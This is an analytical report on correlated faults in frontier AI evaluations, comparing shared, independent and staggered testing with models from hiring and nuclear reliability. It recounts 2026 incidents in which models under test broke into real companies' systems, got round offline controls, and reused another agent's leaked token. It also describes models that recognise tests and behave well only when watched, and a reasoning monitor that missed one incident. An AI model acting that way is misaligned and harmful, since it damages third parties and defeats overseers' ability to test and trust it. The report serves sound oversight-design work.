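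Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI could become, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But as of 2 December there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, objected that large companies could afford Amodei's rules but smaller ones could not. Representative Greg Casar thought a slowdown was too weak and wanted a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

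The design of a slowdown would also affect how close together developers' dates fall. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a given capability level. Suppose three developers reach a legal limit in March, April and June. If the government raises the limit for everyone in July, all three can go ahead at the same time. If each must instead wait 90 days after reaching the limit, they go ahead in about June, July and September. Letting each developer proceed once it proves its own safeguards work would probably keep the dates apart too. A common limit could therefore bunch releases even though its supporters never asked for common dates.

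### When a better shared algorithm gives worse results

One good test for everyone may seem better than several weaker ones, but research on hiring gives a reason for doubt. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can make worse decisions overall by switching to a more accurate algorithm if they all switch to the same one. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe the model and defend shared algorithms against several objections. (Raghavan worked on both.)

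In the model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate public one. The firms' own algorithms make independent mistakes.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose a firm is choosing among three candidates, worth 10, 1 and 0 to it. A private algorithm ranks them correctly 70% of the time, and the public one does so 85% of the time. When an algorithm is wrong, it puts the best candidate last and moves the other two up.

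1. If the first firm's ranking is correct, it hires the best candidate. The second firm hires the next best, whichever algorithm it uses.
2. If the first firm's ranking is wrong, it hires the candidate worth 1. The best candidate is still available.
3. If the second firm uses a separate algorithm, it has a good chance of noticing the best candidate.
4. If it uses the same algorithm, it repeats the mistake and hires the worst.

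With private algorithms, the firms miss the best candidate only if both rankings are wrong, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, compared with 15% with the public algorithm. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire, allowing for the random order.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses private | Other firm uses public |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 5.05 | 4.60 |
| Public | 5.95 | 4.75 |

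Each firm does better with the public algorithm whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they average 4.75 instead of 5.05. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved, under certain assumptions, that however accurate the private algorithms are, some more accurate public algorithm has this effect. A shared algorithm can also help. In this example, one that was right 95% of the time would raise the average to 5.25.

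Hedden and Raghavan accept that independent algorithms can bring more information to a decision, but reply that a shared system could combine them all and so do at least as well. They aren't sure this is practical. For AI evaluations, the equivalent would be a common set of tests drawn from several independent evaluators.

A shared hiring algorithm does not necessarily make a candidate more likely to be shut out of every job. With two jobs and three candidates, one person will be left without a job under any system. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being that person, whether or not the firms share a ranking. A shared algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find and remove, because its ranking directly determines who gets hired.

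They also consider whether a shared algorithm makes cheating easier, since applicants have only one target. They answer that applicants can also game one firm's algorithm when firms use different ones, and that averaging several algorithms rewards real improvement more. Developers are similarly tempted to train models for a particular test, so a common set of varied tests would probably be harder to cheat than a single test.

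The defence against the charge of exclusion doesn't apply to AI failures, because it depends on a fixed number of jobs, where one applicant's loss is another's gain. A test can miss any number of dangerous models, and no safe model has to take their place.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also measures outcomes by the average quality of the people hired. On that measure, two bad hires do twice the harm of one, but two AI failures together can do far more than twice the harm of one. The value of an independent second opinion does carry over from their model to AI.

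### A blind spot in a common test

Suppose harm grows faster than the number of failures, so that one faulty launch causes 1 unit of harm and two cause 10. Two developers' models have the same dangerous fault, and the percentages are the same as before. Two separate evaluators would each catch the fault 70% of the time, independently. A better common test would catch it 85% of the time, but would always give the same result for both models.

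| Arrangement | No faulty launch | One | Two | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, private results | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| Common test | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| Separate tests, shared results | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The common test cuts the expected number of faulty launches from 0.6 to 0.3 but makes a double failure more likely. It does more harm than separate tests with private results if two faulty launches are more than seven times as bad as one.

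The last row assumes that both developers fix the fault if either evaluator finds it. It has the lowest expected harm, but both tests have to finish before either model launches. That is a good argument for a common audit window in which the evaluators run different tests.

Sharing results helps only if at least one evaluator looks for the fault. If all evaluators chose their tests from developers' safety policies, most of which leave out manipulation, every model that was dangerously good at manipulating people could pass, and the agreement between evaluators would make the results look more reliable.

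## Whether one evaluator's fault can reach many developers

A shared evaluator can do harm through its own equipment as well as through what its tests miss. In 2026, one testing company's exercises accidentally gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google access to the internet, and some of those models broke into real organisations' systems. This is a well-documented case of one cause affecting rival developers, and the known test dates were months apart.

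### The Irregular incidents

The company was Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that developers hire to test how well their unreleased models can hack. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models run without the usual safeguards against hacking so that the developer can see what they are capable of.

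The accounts of Irregular and its customers suggest this sequence:

1. Irregular built a simulated network, and the instructions told the model that it had no internet access.
2. The test machines had a live internet connection anyway.
3. In almost every run the model stayed inside the simulation. In a few, it had trouble reaching its fictional target and looked elsewhere.
4. It found a real system online, usually took it for part of the exercise, and broke in.

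Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, reports a second mistake, in which Irregular invented a company name that matched a real domain. Different models attacked that domain, and the incident involved "a few" customers, so models from rival developers may have broken into the same company.

The fullest account from a customer is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, involving an early version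 of Opus 4.6, from transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The other developers have said less. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta said its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and quoted Irregular as calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Gemini got into the companies' systems by guessing a password or using publicly available login details. Google said the model stopped each time.

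Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular says the problem came from a "single evaluation scenario" and that the disclosures don't describe materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Withdrawing one exercise would have solved the problem if Irregular is right, but if Anthropic is right, the fault was in how the two companies set up test machines more generally, and any exercise with the same settings could have gone wrong.

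Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made the related objection, in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents. The open connection explains all of them and the matching name only some. In the IAEA's terms, the connection was the latent fault, and the trigger could be a matching name, an unreachable target or anything else that led a model to look online.

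The companies also describe the error differently. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular over internet access. Meta attributed the error to Irregular alone, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*. Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the matching name, and noted that realistic tests sometimes need internet access.

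The July attack on Hugging Face doesn't belong on this list, although The Irish Times links Irregular to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the attack happened during OpenAI's internal evaluations, where the models got round controls meant to keep them offline. Irregular's models didn't have to get round such controls. A model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also went beyond its test that summer, because the list of allowed connections was too permissive. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), which republishes the ComplexDiscovery article, warns against treating all these cases as one repeated failure.

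### When the tests took place

| Developer and model | Test | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | September |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, research model | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google: Gemini, version unknown | May | Told by Irregular in late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI: model unknown | Unknown | Told by Irregular on 29 July | 4 August |
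| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown | Told by Irregular, probably in late July | By 6 August |

Meta's dates are the least certain. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reported Meta's confirmation on 6 August. Financial Express says Irregular told Meta immediately after the incident, while Hindustan Times says Irregular told Meta after identifying the breach, which could have been much later. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July.

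Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta made their disclosures within about a week of each other, but the tests were more spread out. Tests in January and April fit the usual run-up to the launches of Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Google's test followed in May. Two developers haven't given dates, so some tests may have overlapped, but the fault clearly didn't depend on overlap, since it affected models tested at least four months apart.

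The disclosures came close together because one discovery led to the next. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts two days later. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Anyone who dated the incidents by their disclosure would wrongly conclude that the failures themselves happened in a burst.

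Testing on different dates therefore didn't stop the fault from spreading, but it gave Irregular and its customers a chance to find the fault between tests. Nobody did. If someone had found the open connection in February, Irregular could have closed it before the tests in April and May. If all four developers had tested in the same week of January, nobody could have used one developer's incident to protect the others.

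The fault would have been hard to find by reading a few transcripts. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If six runs go wrong and a reviewer reads a random tenth of all runs, the chance of missing all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

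Yet a fault this rare can still reach every customer, because evaluators run so many simulations. If each simulation has a probability r of an incident and a developer's models go through n of them, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is 1 in 10,000 and n is 20,000, each developer has about an 86% chance of at least one incident, and the chance that all four have one is about 56%. With 5,000 simulations each, these chances fall to 39% and 2%. The formula doesn't depend on when the simulations are run, so spacing them out makes no difference unless someone finds the fault in between.

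Another incident that July shows how simultaneous testing can itself cause problems. On 25 July AISI, the UK government's testing body, began a cyber evaluation with internet access deliberately switched on. It recorded 19 events in which models went beyond their permitted scope. According to OpenAI's statement, GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two and another developer's model, evidently Mythos 5, for the rest. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public, so one model's misconduct made the other's easier. Testing the models a few weeks apart might have prevented this, provided AISI had removed the token between tests.

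### How few evaluators there are

Irregular and METR have both examined models from all four of these developers. The table lists the 2026 models that each evaluator is publicly known to have examined. A dash means that no test is publicly known, though one may have taken place.

| Evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Opus 4.6 (early version), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | Unnamed model | Gemini, version unknown | Muse Spark 1.1 |
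| UK AISI | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | – | – |
| METR | Internal models | Internal models | Internal models | Internal models |
| US government | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | – | – |

METR also investigates accidents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events from 7 to 13 July. Anthropic has since hired METR to investigate the Irregular incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. If METR's way of reading transcripts were flawed, the flaw could affect routine assessments and accident investigations at several companies.

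An evaluator can also lose access to several developers' models at once. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, which had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director told Parliament that nobody outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Those models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

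It isn't clear when this policy began. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported a senior US official's statement that it had applied to "every new frontier model", but AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the policy led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave no explanation.

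The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Reuters' account, carried by The Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, says the companies and a Trump spokesperson didn't immediately respond to questions. If the reports are right, a single request removed the same outside check from two rivals' launches on the same day, without requiring any fault at AISI. American officials still planned to review the models, but the models would have had one fewer independent examiner.

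### Broken environments and shared blind spots

The Irregular case involved a broken test environment, a fault that leaves evidence such as network logs and victims. An evaluator can also have a blind spot and miss the same problem in every model it tests. A blind spot is harder to find because every model gets a good report and nobody has a reason to investigate. There is no public evidence that Irregular's error caused a dangerous model to pass its tests.

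A break-in required both the open connection and a model that would attack what it found. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic's research model eventually stopped, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, so stopping may have been luck. Irregular says the incident is weak evidence about any particular model because the domain was easy to break into. Anthropic at first thought the problem was mostly operational, but later concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

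Nothing in Anthropic's own pre-release audits had indicated misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. This is evidence of a gap in one developer's testing, but it doesn't prove that other evaluators had the same gap. METR had reported in May that agents often overstepped their limits on hard tasks, so at least one outside evaluator had seen a milder version of the problem.

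Models that recognise tests could cause every evaluator to miss the same faults. If a model behaves well whenever a scenario looks artificial, it will pass every artificial-looking test, and agreement among five evaluators who use such tests will be little stronger as evidence than one evaluator's opinion. Anthropic's follow-up questions give some reason for concern, because Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

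Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. When Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The successors did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might wrongly convince themselves that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

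Automated monitors can share a blind spot too. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact. It caught every incident Anthropic tried it on except the Mythos 5 incident, where the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If several evaluators used similar monitors, the same line of reasoning could lead them all to miss an incident.

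### More evaluators, rotation and checks

Hiring more evaluators helps with blind spots, up to a point. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous problem is invisible to every available test, for example because the model recognises tests. Otherwise, each evaluator independently misses it 30% of the time. With k evaluators, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ᵏ.

That gives 37% for one evaluator, 18% for two and 12% for three. Adding more evaluators never brings the figure below 10%, and reducing it further requires a new kind of test.

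More evaluators also mean more test environments that could break. The table adds an independent 5% chance that each evaluator's environment has a fault like Irregular's, on the assumption that the fault affects every developer who uses that environment.

| Arrangement for four developers | Broken environment affects at least one developer | Affects all four | All evaluators miss a problem in a given model |
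|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator tests everyone | 5% | 5% | 37% |
| Four evaluators, one per developer | 19% | 0.0006% | 37% |
| Four evaluators, each tests everyone | 19% | 19% | 11% |

Giving each developer its own evaluator almost eliminates the chance that a broken test environment affects everyone, but it doesn't reduce evaluators' blind spots. Having every evaluator test every model greatly reduces the chance of missing a problem, but it exposes all the developers to each evaluator's mistakes. The choice depends on which fault does more damage. Millions of people can end up using a model with a missed problem, so it is probably worth accepting some extra risk of accidents during tests, especially if careful checks can make them rarer.

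A common evaluator can also warn other developers when one of them finds a fault, an advantage the table leaves out. Irregular heard about the problem from Anthropic on 27 July and told OpenAI two days later. With separate evaluators, OpenAI might have had to wait for Anthropic's public report, or might never have realised that its own tests had the same problem.

Adding evaluators has other drawbacks. Few people can build realistic hacking exercises, and spreading those people across more organisations could leave each with less expertise. New evaluators also need access to unreleased models, often with safeguards turned off, so each adds another place where someone could misuse or steal the models. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, thinks AI companies couldn't stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Smaller testing firms may well be easier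 to steal from.

A developer that rotated evaluators every few years would get new tests without paying for several sets at once. Rotation would also stop an evaluator from depending on one customer for too long. But the new evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems work, which can take weeks even for experienced researchers, and the developer loses the old one's knowledge. Even annual rotation starting in January would not have helped in the Irregular case, because the known incidents and their discovery all fell between January and August.

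Rotating evaluators among developers could even spread an undetected fault. Suppose four evaluators each test one of four developers and move to a new one every year. If one evaluator's environment has a fault that nobody finds, the fault affects one developer in the first year and has affected all four by the fourth. Without rotation, it would have affected only one.

Checks on the evaluators seem a better remedy for broken environments. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

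- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, since models often look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- Tell the model what it may and may not attack, as an instruction and not as a description of the environment.
- Monitor each run live and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

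Verifying the connection would probably have been enough to prevent the Irregular incidents. AISI's experience provides some evidence that live monitoring also helps. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after its July evaluation started, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detection, whereas Irregular's open connection went unnoticed for about six months.

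Outsiders also need to be able to tell whether the evaluator followed the rules. The Record contrasted Irregular's report, which gave no dates or total number of incidents, with AISI's, which named the models, counted the incidents and promised an independent review. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 7 August Irregular refused to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Google had by then known of its own case for more than a week, but the public learned of it only on 18 September, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said it had seen no need for a public announcement because its model had done no damage.

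In October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Such a rule might have made Google report sooner, depending on what counted as an incident and who received the reports. It would not have revealed the fault in January, when neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew anything had gone wrong. To find it then, someone other than the people who built the test environment would have had to inspect it.

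## Simultaneous, independent and staggered testing compared

Nuclear power plants face a simpler version of this problem. A plant keeps spare diesel generators in case it loses outside power. They stand idle most of the time, so one can break without anyone noticing until the operator tests it. According to reliability formulas, two generators spend less time broken at once if the operator spaces out their tests. Some of that advantage carries over to AI, but less than the formulas suggest.

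### Two generators with separate faults

Suppose each of two generators develops faults at a constant rate λ. The operator tests each one every T months and immediately repairs any fault the test finds. If λT is small, the probability that a generator is faulty s months after its last test is about λs. It rises from zero to λT, drops back to zero at the next test, and averages λT/2.

On a simultaneous schedule, the operator tests both generators on the same day. Each is then faulty with probability λs, so both are faulty with probability (λs)². The average over the whole interval is

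(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λs)² ds = (λT)²/3.

On an independent schedule, the operator picks each generator's test date at random, without regard to the other's. The time since one generator's last test then gives no information about the other's, and we can multiply the two averages:

(λT/2) × (λT/2) = (λT)²/4.

On a staggered schedule, the operator tests the second generator halfway between tests of the first. If the more recent test was s months ago, the other was s + T/2 months ago. The pattern repeats every T/2, so the average is

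(2/T) ∫₀^(T/2) λs × λ(s + T/2) ds = 5(λT)²/24.

The results are 8/24 for simultaneous tests, 6/24 for independent tests and 5/24 for staggered tests. Simultaneous tests do worst because both generators reach their riskiest weeks, just before a test, at the same time. With staggered tests, when one generator is due for a test, the other has recently passed one.

Simultaneous tests make these generators' failures slightly correlated, even though the generators have no fault in common. If each generator has a 10% chance of developing a fault between tests, φ is about 0.02 on a simultaneous schedule and −0.01 on a staggered one.

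### A fault in both

Suppose a single cause, such as a bad batch of fuel, disables both generators at a random moment. If a test of either one reveals the problem and the operator repairs both straight away, the fault lasts until the next test of either generator.

- With simultaneous tests, the next test is anywhere from 0 to T months away, so the average wait is T/2.
- With independent dates, the wait lasts until the earlier of two random dates. The chance that neither test has happened after t months is (1 − t/T)². Integrating that from 0 to T gives an average of T/3.
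- With staggered tests, there is a test every T/2 months, so the average wait is T/4.

The table assumes annual tests, a 10% chance per year of a separate fault in each generator, and a 1% chance per year of a common fault.

| Average days per year with both generators faulty | Simultaneous | Independent | Staggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| From separate faults | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| From a common fault | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
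| Total | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The common fault accounts for more than half the total on every schedule, even though it is ten times rarer than a fault in a given generator.

Staggered testing works better than independent testing because independently chosen dates sometimes fall close together. But with two components, independent dates provide two-thirds of the benefit of staggering without coordination, for both separate and common faults. With four components, a fault common to all of them goes undetected for an average of T/2 under simultaneous testing, T/5 under independent testing and T/8 under staggered testing, so independent dates provide 80% of the benefit. If this result holds for AI, avoiding a shared deadline matters more than spacing the tests evenly.

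Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2023), in *A Reflection on Time and Parameters in Common Mode/Cause Failures*, give a similar rule for m components. Evenly staggered tests make a common-cause failure of all m about m times less likely than simultaneous tests do. They also point out that when only some components share the fault, the tests of those components may be unevenly spaced. Suppose an evaluator examines three developers four months apart, and two of them have the same fault. The gaps between those two developers' tests are four and eight months. The average wait for the next of these tests is 3.3 months, compared with 3 months if the two were evenly spaced and 6 months if they were simultaneous.

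### The alpha-factor model

Plant risk analysts often estimate common-cause failures with the alpha-factor model, which starts from records of past failures. For a pair of components, α₁ is the share of failure events that involved one component, and α₂ is the share that involved both. The model uses these shares and Qₜ, the total probability that a particular component fails, to estimate Q₂, the probability that both fail from a common cause.

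NUREG/CR-5485, a 1998 guide to common-cause failures in nuclear plants, has separate formulas for the two test schemes. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, sets out both. For two components they become:

| Test scheme | Formula | With α₂ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Q₂ = 2α₂Qₜ / (α₁ + 2α₂) | 0.095 Qₜ |
| Staggered | Q₂ = α₂Qₜ | 0.05 Qₜ |

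Staggering seems to halve the risk, but the formulas also rely on different interpretations of the records. Suppose the records contain 95 single failures and 5 double ones.

1. If the operator tested both generators together, those 100 events included 105 broken generators. Ten of the 105 broke as part of a pair, which is 9.5%.
2. If the operator staggered the tests, each event began with one generator failing its test. The operator then checked the other and found it broken in 5 cases out of 100, which is 5%.

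The right formula therefore depends on how operators were testing when they collected the data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this point in its slides and adds that its plant models assume all the data came from staggered tests.

Degonish, of the power company Vistra, shows how estimates of common failures to start in diesel generators depend on whether the failure records are assumed to come from staggered or simultaneous tests. If the records came from staggered tests, the estimated probability of a common failure is about 1.9 in 100,000 for staggered testing and 3.2 in 100,000 for simultaneous testing. If they came from simultaneous tests, the estimates fall to 1.3 and 1.9. The first assumption is probably right for diesel generators, because plants normally stagger those tests to keep some backup power available. But the records contain only one common failure to start,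 alongside about 145 separate ones, and the estimates also draw on data from other equipment.

Teams on Constellation, NASA's former programme to return people to the Moon, could use either the simultaneous or the staggered formula. Stott, Britton and colleagues wrote in *Common Cause Failure Modeling* that a design could look safer than its rival just because its analysts had chosen the staggered formula. They recommended using the simultaneous formula for every design, however the engineers planned to test it.

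That criticism doesn't refute the T/2 and T/4 results, which compare different schedules for the same fault. Stott and colleagues accept that staggering may have benefits, including one that the standard model leaves out. Different people may run the separate tests, so one person's mistake is less likely to affect every component. An AI evaluator could get the same benefit by giving each developer's audit to a different team, even if the audits happen in the same week.

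The T/4 result depends on what Krcal and Bäckström call the "perfect testing assumption" in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum* (2014). Under this assumption, when generator A passes a test, the analyst rules out every common fault that involves A. A more cautious analyst might decide that B's total chance of failure hasn't changed and treat B as more likely to have some other fault, which makes the benefit of staggering smaller. Bäckström and colleagues warn that analysts may overstate the benefit of staggering if a passed test doesn't exclude the common fault.

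### Testing the others when one fails

Staggered tests work best when a failure in one component leads the operator to check the rest. Uryasev and Samanta (1996), in *Failure-Dependent Test, Repair, and Shutdown Strategies*, call this failure-dependent testing. They compare four responses when one of a pair fails:

- do no extra tests;
- test the other one, and shut down the plant if both have failed from a common cause;
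- repair the failed one urgently, within a shorter time than the rules normally allow;
- repair the failed one and then test the other.

In American plants, the rules require follow-up on the other generator within 24 hours of finding one inoperable, according to Degonish.

Suppose instead that nobody follows up. A common fault stays in the second generator until its own test. With annual tests, the average waits are:

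| Months until | Simultaneous | Independent | Staggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generator's test | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Second generator's test | 6 | 8 | 9 |

With follow-up, the operator repairs both generators at the first test. Without it, each generator is faulty for an average of six months under every schedule. Staggering still reduces the time when both are faulty, but it increases the time when at least one is faulty by the same amount.

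Staggering audits reduces the total time that AI models spend with a common fault only if the first developer to find it tells the others. If developers keep their findings to themselves, staggering would still help customers with a fallback model, because the two models would be faulty together for less time, but it would not help customers who rely on one model.

In one respect, AI developers could follow up on a failure more easily than power plant operators, because an evaluator can test a copy of an AI model while customers keep using the original. At a power plant, testing the second generator may put it out of service while the first is already broken.

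Developers did something like this in July 2026, though no rule required it, when the Hugging Face attack prompted the search that found Irregular's open internet connection.

### How AI differs from standby generators

The generator formulas assume identical parts, a steady supply of new faults and tests that always work. None of these holds for AI.

Standard common-cause models require every component to have the same chance of failure and every pair to be equally likely to fail together. Bäckström and colleagues note that even generators at two different plants can violate these conditions. AI models violate them more seriously, since models from the same company tend to make more similar errors than models from different companies. A clean result for one company's model may therefore be some evidence about its next model but very little about a competitor's.

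Evaluators also miss faults. Suppose each test has a 50% chance of catching a common fault, independently of the others. Two simultaneous tests catch it 75% of the time, so detection takes 1.33 annual rounds on average. The average wait is 6 months for the first round plus 4 months for later rounds, or 10 months. When tests are staggered six months apart, detection takes two tests on average, so the average wait is 3 months for the first test plus 6 months for later tests, or 9 months. With independent dates, the average is about 9.3 months.

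The advantage of staggering therefore shrinks from three months to one. A test that always caught the fault would reduce the wait to six months even on a simultaneous schedule, so improving the test would help more than staggering it. If every evaluator consistently misses the same fault, it remains on any schedule until an incident reveals it.

The third difference is that AI developers introduce many faults when they release a model, not at random times between releases. Anthropic released about 12 models in under 11 months of 2026. An annual audit might examine one of them, and a fault in another might appear and disappear between audits. Testing a model before its release makes more sense, but staggering then has a new drawback, because the first model reaches the public before anyone has tested the second.

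Suppose two rival models share a dangerous fault. Each model's pre-release test has a 70% chance of catching it, independently of the other, and the developers share results. If model A launches first, there is also a one in three chance that ordinary use of it reveals the fault before model B launches. Once the fault is found, both developers fix it.

| Arrangement | Neither launches with the fault | Only A does | Both do |
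|---|---|---|---|
| Test together, launch together | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Test and launch A, then test and launch B | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Test together, launch A, then launch B | 91% | 3% | 6% |

Staggering the tests as well as the launches reduces the chance of a double failure, but A is much more likely to launch with the fault because its developer can't wait for B's result. If one faulty launch does 1 unit of harm and two do 10, the expected harm is 0.90, 0.84 and 0.63 for the three rows. These figures count A's faulty launch in full even though its developer later repairs the fault, so they somewhat overstate the harm in the second and third rows. Testing together and launching apart still does best, because both developers see both results before either launches.

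### How often to audit

Auditing more often shortens the life of a fault, but each audit takes work and can cause accidents of its own, as the Irregular tests did. Reliability engineers calculate the best interval by balancing the harm from testing against the harm from waiting. In a simplified version of their calculation, an audit costs as much as leaving a fault in place for c days, and faults arrive at rate λ per day. The average daily cost is

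c/T + λT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2c/λ).

If an audit costs as much as ten days with a fault and a developer introduces two faults a year, the best interval is about 60 days. With one fault every two years, it is about 120 days. A fourfold difference in the fault rate changes the interval only twofold, so a rough estimate of λ may be enough to set a sensible schedule. Measuring c is harder, because a company and the public may disagree about how bad a fault is.

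Staggering audits can also substitute for doing them more often. Suppose four developers each have one audit a year, spaced three months apart, and share everything the auditors find. A fault common to all four lasts an average of 1.5 months. Simultaneous audits would have to take place every three months to achieve the same result, which means 16 audits a year instead of 4. Staggering has this advantage only for common faults. A fault that only one developer has would last an average of six months with annual audits, compared with 1.5 months with quarterly ones.

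Annual audits alone look too infrequent for AI. Brundage and colleagues would add continuous monitoring and extra reviews. The formula supports these additions if faults arrive with each release, but it assumes that every audit finds every fault. Repeating a weak audit six times a year could be expensive and still miss the same problem each time.

### Staggered audit dates

The simplest option is to give each developer a different audit month. Going first is only a small disadvantage, because an audit of a company's practices doesn't have to interrupt sales of its models. But later developers can learn what the auditors ask and prepare for it, so the order should change from year to year, which could be done by lottery.

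A regulator might not have to assign each developer a testing month. If developers gradually settled on different dates under a rule requiring tests every twelve months, they would get much of the benefit of staggered testing. But this could take years, and several developers could still choose December.

Staggered audits would make developers harder to compare, since a developer that passes in January may have replaced the audited model by October. Bäckström and colleagues give an example of a plant whose operator tests its four backup systems in pairs. As a compromise, auditors could do the same with four developers, examining two together each year and the other two six months later. A fault common to all four would then last three months on average, compared with six under simultaneous audits and 1.5 under fully staggered ones. Changing the pairs each year would let auditors compare every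 developer with every other within three years.

### A common test before staggered releases

In the earlier example, the best arrangement was to test rival models together and launch them apart. It is also the hardest to carry out. Developers would have to finish their models at about the same time, or the first to finish would have to wait for the others. Developers that launched later would then have to hold back tested models while their rivals won customers.

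Taking turns might even out the disadvantage of launching second over several releases, but only if the releases are equally valuable. A developer with a breakthrough model would have a strong reason to quit the arrangement when its turn came to launch second. Launching first is also risky, because the first developer's customers discover any fault the tests missed.

Rivals who agreed on the order of their launches would also risk breaking competition law, because such an agreement looks more like a joint slowdown than a joint safety test. A government could set the order itself, which would avoid an agreement between companies but let officials favour one of them.

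Staged access is a way for one developer to get some of the same benefit without a rival's cooperation. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 for trusted partners lasted 13 days. If a fault takes an average of 30 days of use to surface, at a constant rate, the chance of finding it in 13 days is

1 − e^(−13/30) ≈ 35%.

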